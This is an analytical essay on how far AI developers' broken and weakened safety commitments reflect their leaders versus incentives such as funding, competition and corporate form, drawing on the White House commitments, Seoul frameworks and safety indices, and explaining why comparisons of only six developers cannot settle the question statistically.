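# Separating leadership effects from incentives when explaining AI developers' breach records

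## Broken safety commitments and the two explanations for them

Safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test, secure and release their models. Developers are the companies that build the most capable models; the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Nearly all the promises date from 2023 or later, and most are voluntary. The developers have broken or loosened many of them, some developers more than others.

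Observers explain broken safety commitments in two ways. One explanation is what a company's leaders believe about the dangers of AI and how much weight they give to keeping their word. The other is incentives that would act on any leader of the same company: its need for funding, its competitive position, its mix of products, its corporate form and the law. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because there are only about six companies to compare and there have been few changes of leadership.

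### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to publish a report on each significant new release. Other commitments were looser, such as working "toward" information sharing. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could release a weaker model without a report and not break them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering the same subjects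 took effect.

Nine more companies signed later, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. xAI never signed. When the White House announced the September group, it changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Whether the commitments cover a release can therefore depend on which wording applies. The White House set no penalties and created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

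All six leading developers signed the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The framework would set out how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The full text survives in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial archive copy. In it, each company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risks below its thresholds. The signatories could change their approach, provided that they publicly explained the change and gave their reasons.

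METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All six leading developers were among them. A pause pledge is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if safeguards fall short. Nine of the frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. xAI's had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

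Some safety commitments are no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The industry also still makes voluntary commitments, and in October 2026 it signed on to a safety pact from President Trump, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* topic page.

### Breaches and weakenings

A breach is a failure to keep a published commitment while it is in force. A weakening is a revision that removes or loosens a commitment before the developer has breached it. Suppose a developer has promised a safety report with every major release. If it releases a major model in June without a report, it has breached the commitment. If it revises the promise in May, so that reports will follow "where practical", and then releases the model without one, it has weakened the commitment without breaching it.

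Breaches and weakenings need separate counts. Adding them together would treat a company that openly weakens a commitment the same as one that hides a breach, while ignoring weakenings would reward companies for rewriting their policies quickly. A developer's breach record is therefore a dated list of both, set against the commitments it had made, because a company that made few commitments has fewer it could breach. xAI, for example, cannot have breached the White House commitments because it never signed them.

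The Seoul commitments let a signatory loosen its framework if it publishes its reasons, but a signatory that does so without explanation has both weakened its framework and breached its promise to explain changes. A company that drops its pause pledge entirely and gives reasons is harder to classify under these definitions. The Seoul text allows an "approach" to evolve, but it is a stretch to read that as permission to abandon the approach's purpose.

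Missing evidence is a bigger problem than borderline wording. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments gave no clear test of success, so they broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents for evidence of each. A zero means they found no sufficient document, so the company may have broken the commitment or kept it without publishing proof. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and some have reasonable grounds for not disclosing how they protect their model weights.

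### Who leads the developers

A leader is the chief executive, or in some cases the executive in charge of AI. Most of the current leaders were in post before the promises began. Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*), although by August its president, Greg Brockman, was running the company day to day (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In October, Mark Zuckerberg was Meta's chief executive and Alexandr Wang was its chief AI officer (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Wang still held that title on 23 November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Mustafa Suleyman was chief executive of Microsoft AI on 8 November (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). The other names below, and all the starting years, come from the companies' longer public history.

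| Developer | Chief executive, and since when | Executive in charge of AI, and since when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, 2019 (out for five days in November 2023) | Altman, with Brockman running daily operations in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, 2021 | Amodei |
| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, 2015 | Demis Hassabis, 2010 at DeepMind, 2023 at the merged Google DeepMind |
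| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 2004 | Alexandr Wang, 2025 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, 2023 | Musk |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, 2014 | Mustafa Suleyman, 2024 |

No company in the table has changed its chief executive since July 2023, apart from Altman's five-day removal from OpenAI. The same chief executives have therefore been in charge for almost the whole history of safety commitments. The only new leaders are one level below chief executive, at Meta and Microsoft.

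### The case for incentives

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blames a lack of regulation. Without it, Tegmark argues in Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, companies have a reason to rush out products before their rivals do "even if they have the best intentions". If that is right, replacing one well-meaning chief executive with another will not help. Tegmark compares AI with a sandwich shop, which has to satisfy a health inspector before it sells anything. He wants AI companies to have to prove to a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that a model is safe before they sell it.

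The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the question *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* with two examples from other industries: Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were under pressure to get products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors, and both are still giants. These cases are good evidence that cutting corners can be profitable, but weaker evidence that any management in the same position would have cut the same corners.

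The best support for the incentive explanation is that developers with quite different leaders have acted alike, which suggests a shared pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pause pledges, some of them citing competitors. A stronger version of the argument adds that a company that holds back stops being competitive, so only profit-seeking companies stay at the frontier.

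A shared pressure such as competition, however, can explain a general retreat from safety commitments but not why some developers have worse records than others. For that, the incentive explanation needs pressures that differ between companies. There are plenty of candidates. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, while OpenAI depends on outside investors and in August 2026 was aiming for a stock-market listing in 2027, according to Parekh. But researchers would have to check whether each candidate explains the differences in the companies' records.

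### The case for leaders

The leadership explanation begins with how much the commitments leave to judgement. Seoul signatories set their own thresholds and decide whether a model stays below them. Someone at each company has to make that decision, usually with a launch date approaching. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews severe risks. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

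The people with this power disagree about the danger. Amodei puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, a figure that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites against Anthropic. Zuckerberg, asked in a 2016 interview whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". The institute's reviewers write that the leaders of Mistral, a French developer, consistently play down the risks of the most advanced models. Two leaders who disagree this much may well make different decisions when faced with the same ambiguous test result and deadline. Altman seems to think that a leader has this freedom. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he holds that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

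The reviewers point to leaders' powers and attitudes, but they do not establish that leaders account for the differences between records. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share its worries. This may affect how the panel characterises executives who do not share them.

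Leaders' beliefs are also hard to separate from incentives as a cause. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" left extinction out. Perhaps the evidence changed his mind, or perhaps running a company that needed investors and friendly regulators did. In the second case, the belief is partly a product of incentives and shouldn't be attributed entirely to the leader. Public statements are also an unreliable guide to belief. The same reviewers saw a gap between reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and what their companies did.

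### What a leadership effect is

A leadership effect is the difference between a developer's record and the record it would have had under another available leader in the same circumstances. For example, a developer might break three of its ten commitments in a year under chief executive A. Under B, whom the board also considered for the job, it would have broken one, given the same investors, the same laws and the same rival launching in the same month. The leadership effect of having A rather than B is then two additional breaches.

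The definition compares A only with available leaders because someone who would keep every promise, but whom no board would appoint, is not a useful comparison. It also separates effect from blame. If B would have broken the same three commitments, the leadership effect is zero, even if A personally ordered every breach and deserves criticism for it. Nobody can observe what B would have done that year, so every estimate of the effect has to use a substitute for it.

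A simple model helps to keep the possible causes apart:

*record = developer + year + leader + circumstances + chance*

The record is the number of breaches in a year, given the commitments in force (weakenings are counted separately). The developer term covers the company's stable features, such as a corporate form that has not changed. The year term covers what affects every developer at once, such as a new law. The circumstances term covers pressures that vary between companies and over time, such as a funding round or a rival's launch. Chance covers the remaining variation. Incentives are spread over the developer, year and circumstances terms, while the leadership effect is how much the record would change if one leader replaced another and everything else stayed the same.

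Suppose developers average two breaches a year, and one developer, under the same chief executive throughout, has five. Suppose also that the year, the circumstances and chance contribute nothing unusual. The three extra breaches could come entirely from the company, entirely from its leader, or one from the company and two from the leader. All of these fit the data perfectly, because the data never show the company and the leader apart. More years under the same person would not help. According to the table, all six developers are in this position at chief executive level.

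The model also assumes that a leader adds the same number of breaches under any amount of pressure, which is probably wrong. Two chief executives might behave identically while money is plentiful and act differently only when a competitor is about to launch. The difference between them would then depend on the pressure, so there would be no single answer to how much of the record is due to leaders and how much to incentives.

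### Why the answer matters

If leaders explain the record, the remedy is to choose them better and to remove those who break their word. That falls to boards and shareholders, but nobody at Meta can remove Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of the votes. If incentives explain it, a new chief executive would soon break the same promises, and the remedy is rules that bind every developer, or liability that makes breaches expensive. Agreements between companies can also change the incentives. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the top labs to coordinate on safety, including by disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

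Mistaking an incentive problem for a leadership problem is worse than the reverse. A board that dismisses a chief executive over an incentive problem gets the same breaches under the next one, and may lose a year believing that it has fixed something. A legislature that writes rules when the real problem is bad leaders still gets some benefit, because rules bind bad leaders too, although a hostile leader will look for gaps and a conscientious one will do unnecessary paperwork. The case for changing leaders therefore depends on a leadership effect, at least if the aim is a better record and not punishment, while the case for regulation does not depend entirely on the incentive explanation.

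The two explanations can both be true. Competition may push every developer towards breaking promises while some leaders give way sooner than others. Leadership and incentives also affect each other. Investors who want fast releases favour executives who will deliver them, and a founder who distrusts investors may pick a corporate form that limits their influence.

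## Building a breach record that can be compared

Outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits. Anyone who wants to compare breach records therefore has to build them from company documents, news reports and archived web pages. This involves many small decisions, and some can change which developer looks worst.

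### Recording commitments and breaches

Starting from a list of commitments is safer than starting from a list of scandals, because scandals turn up most often at the companies that reporters watch most closely. Each commitment gets its own row, with the exact wording, the date it took effect, the date it ended and the event that makes it due, such as a model release or a deadline. When a developer revises a commitment, the old row ends and a new one begins. Researchers need archived copies to track these changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without a clear justification. If a developer publishes no change log, comparing two versions line by line may be the only way to spot a weakened commitment.

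When a commitment ended is sometimes a matter of judgement. The White House commitments, for example, run only until regulation replaces them, so a researcher has to decide whether California's Senate Bill 53 ended any of them.

Dates also help distinguish breaking a promise from weakening it. If a developer breaks a promise and then weakens it two weeks later, the record includes both events. A missing report counts as one breach, however long it stays missing.

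The rules also have to cover awkward cases, such as one in the grading sheets of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability, but Microsoft admitted to running a trial deployment of GPT-4 without waiting for the board's approval. The sheets list this under OpenAI, as evidence on its internal review. A breach record should list it under Microsoft, and only if the approval rule was public at the time. If the rule was private, Microsoft broke an agreement with its partner, which may be just as serious but is not a breach of a published commitment.

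In August 2025, Anthropic began training its models on users' conversations by default, and the Future of Life Institute reports that this contributed to a lower grade. The change counts as a weakening only if the researcher treats privacy defaults as safety commitments. Either choice is defensible, but the researcher should make it before looking at the cases and apply it to every developer.

Many promises are too vague to code. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Almost nothing a company does could contradict a promise to consider something. These promises belong on a separate list, because counting them among those a developer could have broken would artificially lower its breach rate. Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's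 own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear, so researchers cannot yet borrow a definition from the law.

Two people should code each row separately, working from excerpts in which somebody else has blacked out the names of the company, its products and its executives. A coder who dislikes Elon Musk might otherwise read an ambiguous xAI document harshly, and that bias would look like a leadership effect. Anyone who follows the industry will still recognise some episodes, so researchers can ask coders to guess the company and then check whether those who guessed correctly scored it differently.

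### Counts and rates

Raw breach counts penalise developers for making many promises. The following invented figures cover one year at two imaginary developers.

| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in force | 20 | 5 |
| Of these, commitments that apply to every release | 5 | 4 |
| Model releases | 2 | 10 |
| Times a commitment fell due | 25 | 41 |
| Breaches | 6 | 3 |
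| Breaches per commitment | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Breaches per time due | 24% | 7% |

A has the worse raw count, with six breaches to B's three. B is worse per commitment, because it made only five commitments and A made 20. But four of B's commitments applied to each of its ten releases, while five of A's applied to each of its two. If every other commitment falls due once a year, B had 41 opportunities to breach a commitment (4 × 10 + 1) and A had 25 (5 × 2 + 15). A is therefore worse per opportunity, with a breach rate of 24% compared with B's 7%.

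Breaches per time due is usually the best of these measures, because it comes closest to measuring how often a developer kept its commitments when they fell due. But routine commitments, such as publishing a report, fall due often and can outweigh in the total a rare one that matters far more, such as a promise to halt a dangerous release. Reporting the two kinds separately is simpler than inventing weights for them.

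The rate of weakenings needs a different denominator, the number of commitments in force at the start of the year. A developer that drops half its commitments in January has fewer left to break, so its breach rate may well fall over the following months. Anyone who looks at the breach rate alone would mistake this for progress.

A developer that has promised nothing has no breach rate, and its entry should be blank rather than zero. Comparing developers only on promises they all made avoids most of this problem. The Seoul commitments are the natural choice because all six leading developers signed them, but each signatory wrote its own framework, and what the frameworks promise varies a lot. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent,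 Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores measure the strength of the promises, not whether the companies kept them. A developer with a detailed framework has given outsiders more ways to find breaches.

### Missing evidence

Developers that disclose more also reveal more of their own failures. If two developers each break four commitments, and outsiders learn of three breaches at the open one and one at the secretive one, the open developer appears three times as bad. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition contains a real example. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its external testing related to its internal use of models, and it indicated that some of the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers told OpenAI to evaluate risks earlier. Its competitors may test just as late, or do worse, without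 anyone outside knowing.

A list of known incidents counts a commitment as kept unless there is evidence of a breach. Wang and colleagues did the opposite and gave no credit without public evidence. Neither rule is neutral, so it makes sense to calculate the breach rate both ways. If the evidence shows that a developer kept four of its ten commitments and broke three, and there is no evidence about the other three, its breach rate is between 30 and 60 percent. When two developers' ranges overlap, ranking them requires an assumption about the commitments that have no evidence.

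Some commitments avoid the problem because outsiders can see a breach. If a company promised to publish a report with each release, anyone can check whether it did.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 30 indicators, which makes 480 decisions. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not news reports or leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

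The average company scored 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic had 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Meta 20. Apple, the last company to sign, had four. No company met all 30, because none had sufficient evidence of helping citizens understand AI.

The gaps between the leading developers are less meaningful than they look. Two of the researchers scored everything independently, knowing which company they were scoring, and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 percent. The full team settled the rest by discussion. The two scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company on average, while OpenAI leads Anthropic by one.

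The paper calls this agreement substantial, but some of it would have happened by chance. If each coder awarded points in about 53 percent of cases, as the final scores do, they would agree on about half the decisions by chance (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is roughly (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.51, which researchers usually call moderate.

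Other choices in the scoring matter as well:

- **Commitments that don't apply.** Companies passed the watermarking indicators automatically if they made no audio or image models. Anthropic's flagship produced only text, so this gave it four free points. Without those four indicators its score is 20 out of 26, or 76.9 percent, almost the same as Google's 76.7.
- **Averaging.** The commitments have between two and seven indicators each. Google beats Microsoft if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft wins by 74 percent to 72 if every commitment does.
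- **Contradictory behaviour.** Companies received credit for a constructive step even if they also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Security for model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but the results section gives 22.9 percent. The averages differ because Palantir has 0 percent in one version and 100 percent in the other. Either average may reflect secrecy more than bad security.

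The bigger limitation for a breach record is that the scores don't show when a company broke a promise or who was in charge at the time. They show only whether, by the end of 2024, the company had published evidence of keeping it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, which makes it closer to a history. Its staff collect evidence on each company from public sources and a survey. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The grades convert to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six.

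| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
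| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic leads every time, by a margin too large for one or two harsh reviewers to explain. Smaller differences are less reliable. In Winter 2025, xAI scored only 0.07 higher than Meta. If one of the eight reviewers had graded Meta a full letter higher in every domain, Meta's score would have risen by at least 0.12, enough to overtake xAI.

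The panel and the questions also change. Four reviewers have served on all four panels, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only those reviewers' grades. For Winter 2025, the institute replaced two tests of model robustness and added three indicators on voluntary initiatives, including whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence. That edition was also the first to give reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and the scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek rose sharply. The guide may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both scores fell in the next edition, which kept the guide.

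Whether a company answers the survey also affects its score. In the first edition, companies that did not engage with it lost a grade step in one domain, and later editions include participation as an indicator. Meta's score rose after it ignored the survey in Winter 2025 but answered it in Summer 2026, while xAI did the reverse and its score fell. The whole information-sharing domain, which includes the survey, accounts for at most about 0.2 of xAI's 0.52 drop. Finding out whether the rest has anything to do with xAI's leaders requires a before-and-after comparison.

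More fundamentally, the index measures safety practices, not whether companies keep their promises. In December 2024 Meta, xAI and Zhipu all received an F for safety frameworks because they had not published one. They had promised at Seoul to do so by early 2025, so none of them had yet broken that promise. In Summer 2026 a reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's own grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. A breach record would show the retreat as a weakening, with no improvement to offset it.

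The first edition had an indicator for compliance with public commitments, which covered any evidence that a company had broken one. It was one of ten indicators in the governance domain and is not listed in later editions.

Another problem with using the index to study leaders is that its grades partly depend on what leaders say. Every edition has an indicator for how leaders talk about catastrophic risk and another for corporate form. A finding that companies with worried leaders score better would therefore be partly true by construction, as would a link between scores and corporate form.

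The effect can be large. In the first edition, xAI scored 2.23 for transparency and communication, the highest of any company. Reviewers praised its communication about risk and its support for a California AI safety bill. Meta scored 0, partly because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed extreme risks. Overall, xAI scored 0.75 and Meta scored 0.65, but across the other five domains xAI averaged 0.45 and Meta averaged 0.80.

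### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

The evidence for the index's first edition ended on 27 November 2024, and Wang and colleagues' evidence ended five weeks later. The two sources therefore cover almost the same period, but they give different rankings for the four developers that appear in both.

| Developer | Wang and colleagues | Index, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% (first) | 1.32 (third) |
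| Anthropic | 80.0% (second) | 2.13 (first) |
| Google | 76.7% (third) | 1.55 (second) |
| Meta | 66.7% (fourth) | 0.65 (fourth) |

OpenAI's refusal to take part in the index's survey does not explain the difference. Even if the penalty for refusing was a full letter grade in one domain, removing it would raise OpenAI's score only to about 1.49, still below Google's.

This matters when someone tests a proposed cause. Suppose the theory is that a company with a large advertising business can afford to keep its promises, while one that depends on investors cannot. Google beats OpenAI on the index, which supports the theory, but OpenAI beats Google on the White House scores. Meta also depends on advertising and comes last on both, which is evidence against the theory. Explanations based on leadership have the same problem. Somebody who credits Dario Amodei with Anthropic's good record can point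 to a lead of 0.58 on the index, but Anthropic is narrowly behind OpenAI on the White House scores.

Measures of openness rank developers in yet another order, which changes over time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored six companies in all of its 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Among those six, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

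One part of the White House data comes close to a breach record. The public-reporting commitment required publication, so missing documents are evidence of a broken promise and not just of reticence. Anthropic met all seven of the commitment's indicators, Google met six, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft met five each. That puts Anthropic first and Google second, as in the index. This is probably the fairest comparison in either source, although the companies differ by only one or two indicators and the scores depend on the September 2023 wording that defines which models the promises cover.

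A researcher should choose a measure before looking at the scores, or report the results for every measure. A study that needs both measures for every developer can include only four of the six. Wang and colleagues did not score xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, and the index has never graded Microsoft.

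## Comparing developers side by side

AI developers differ in much more than who leads them, which makes it hard to identify a leadership effect by asking what the leaders of developers with better records have in common. The table shows five other differences as of the start of December 2026. Each is a possible confounder, meaning that it may influence both who leads a developer and how well it keeps its commitments.

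### How the developers differ

| Developer | Main source of money | Position in AI | Main products | Corporate form | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors | At the front | ChatGPT, for consumers and businesses | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | The board, which the non-profit appoints |
| Anthropic | Investors, including the stock market since November | At the front | Claude, mainly for businesses | Public benefit corporation with a trust | The board: the trust picks four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
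| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising | At the front | Search, cloud computing, Gemini | Part of an ordinary company | The parent company's board, though two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Advertising | Behind | Social networks | Ordinary company | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX | Behind | Grok and the social network X | Part of an ordinary company | In practice, only Musk |
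| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Behind | Office software, cloud computing, Copilot | Ordinary company | The board, which many small shareholders elect |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders.

The two companies that rely on investors are in very different positions. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 when it went public in November, an offering worth about $93.5 billion, after raising $65 billion in May. OpenAI is still private. It cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion when investors showed too little interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised so far at about $11 billion,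 and OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because formal power doesn't always give actual control. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every OpenAI director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Yet when the board fired Altman in 2023, employees revolted, investors applied pressure and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left.

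Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of the board. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders, including Amodei, have a joint share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. They lose that share if the group holding it includes fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Musk's position is simpler because he holds more than 82 percent of SpaceX's voting shares, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

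The columns are also correlated. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two developers with no large older business to help pay for AI, and the only two public benefit corporations. Their lead in Wang and colleagues' scores could therefore mean that depending on investors does no harm, or that the unusual corporate form more than makes up for the harm. With only six developers to compare, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

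Meta and xAI have had the lowest grades of the five leading developers in every edition of the AI Safety Index, which does not grade Microsoft. They are also the only two of the five whose chief executive can outvote all the other shareholders, and the only two trailing the frontier. Perhaps a chief executive whom nobody can remove is bad for safety, or perhaps companies that are trying to catch up cut corners, but we can't tell which from the grades.

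A table like this also describes developers at only one point in time. xAI was a benefit corporation from April 2023 until May 2024, and Future of Life Institute staff date its acquisition by SpaceX to February 2026. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that it has since become SpaceXAI. Explaining a 2024 breach requires facts from 2024, when xAI still relied on outside investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing came too late to explain anything it did before the autumn of 2026.

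The six developers also aren't fully independent of one another, so comparing them provides less evidence than comparing six independent companies would. Google owns non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. Some developers cited competitors when they weakened their pause pledges, so one company's retreat may have helped cause another's.

### Why a regression cannot separate the explanations

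A regression is the usual tool for separating several explanations. It gives each explanation a weight, set so that the predicted records are as close as possible to the real ones. It works well when there are many more cases than explanations. The following example has three invented developers and two explanations.

| Invented developer | Depends on investors | Worried leader | Breach rate | Arbitrary number |
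|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | No | No | 30 | 7 |
| Q | Yes | No | 40 | 31 |
| R | Yes | Yes | 15 | 12 |

P neither depends on investors nor has a worried leader, so its breach rate of 30 percent is the starting level. Q depends on investors and has a rate of 40 percent, so dependence on investors must add 10 points. R depends on investors, has a worried leader, and has a rate of 15 percent, so a worried leader must subtract 25 points. These weights reproduce all three breach rates exactly, and they seem to show that leaders matter more than money.

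But the same two explanations fit the arbitrary numbers just as well, with a starting level of 7, plus 24 for investors and minus 19 for a worried leader. The regression would fit any three numbers perfectly because it has three quantities to choose, the starting level and the two weights.

With six real developers, a regression on five explanations can fit any set of breach records exactly, provided that none of the explanations duplicates the others. The table of developers already has five columns without one for leaders. Using fewer explanations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With six developers and three explanations that are pure noise, a regression will on average seem to explain 60 percent of the variation in the records (3 ÷ (6 − 1)).

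When columns overlap completely, a regression cannot determine their separate weights. If being a public benefit corporation lowered a developer's breach rate by 20 points and depending on investors raised it by 10, OpenAI and Anthropic would be 10 points below the rest. They would also be 10 points below the rest if corporate form lowered the rate by 10 points and investors made no difference.

To estimate Sam Altman's contribution to OpenAI's breach record, a researcher adds a fixed effect, a column with a one wherever Altman is in charge and a zero everywhere else. In a comparison of the six developers, that column is identical to the one for OpenAI, so the regression cannot separate Altman from the company. Years under another chief executive would help, as would executives who have led two developers, but there are few of either.

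Researchers can get around this by replacing the leader's name with a trait that several leaders can share, such as having publicly worried about catastrophe. But with only six developers, a trait could match their breach records by accident.

### How often chance produces a perfect match

Suppose that three of the six leaders are worried about catastrophe and three are not, and that the worried leaders' developers all have good records while the other three developers have bad ones. A comparison of six companies could hardly give a clearer result.

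There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six (6 × 5 × 4, divided by 3 × 2 × 1). If leaders' worries had nothing to do with the records, each would be equally likely, and only one of the 20 gives the perfect match. The probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance, known as the p-value, is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05. Many researchers treat 0.05 as the borderline for taking a result seriously, and this comparison cannot produce a lower p-value.

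That figure is one-sided, which means it counts only matches in the direction the researcher predicted. If the researcher would also have published the opposite finding, that worried leaders have worse records, two of the 20 arrangements count and the p-value is 0.10.

A single swap raises the p-value to 0.50, because if only two of the three worried leaders run developers with good records, 10 of the 20 arrangements match at least that well. Leaving out Microsoft, as anyone using the AI Safety Index must, also weakens the test. There are only 10 ways to split five developers into a two and a three, so even a perfect match gives a p-value of 0.10.

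Full rankings would give a stronger test. Six developers can be ranked in 720 orders, so if the order of their records exactly matched the order of how worried their leaders were, the p-value would be about 0.001. But the test needs a ranking that people can trust, and the two sets of scores from late 2024 put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in different orders.

The 0.05 also assumes that the researcher chose the trait before looking at the records. Leaders have a great many traits. They are founders or hired managers, scientists or not, rich from the company's shares or not. Suppose someone considers 20 yes-or-no traits, and that a coin flip decides whether each developer's leader has each one. A single trait can fall across six developers in 64 ways (2⁶). Two of these line up perfectly with the record: every developer with a good record has the trait and no other does, or the reverse. Each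 trait therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect match, and the chance that at least one of the 20 manages it is

*1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47*

A researcher who tries 20 meaningless traits has a 47 percent chance of finding one that appears to explain the breach record perfectly. With 22 traits, the chance is slightly more than half.

Real traits overlap, since founders tend to own more shares than hired managers, and this lowers the figure somewhat. But company traits also count, as does each alternative way of measuring the record. Someone who has followed these companies for years has probably considered more than 20 explanations without writing any of them down.

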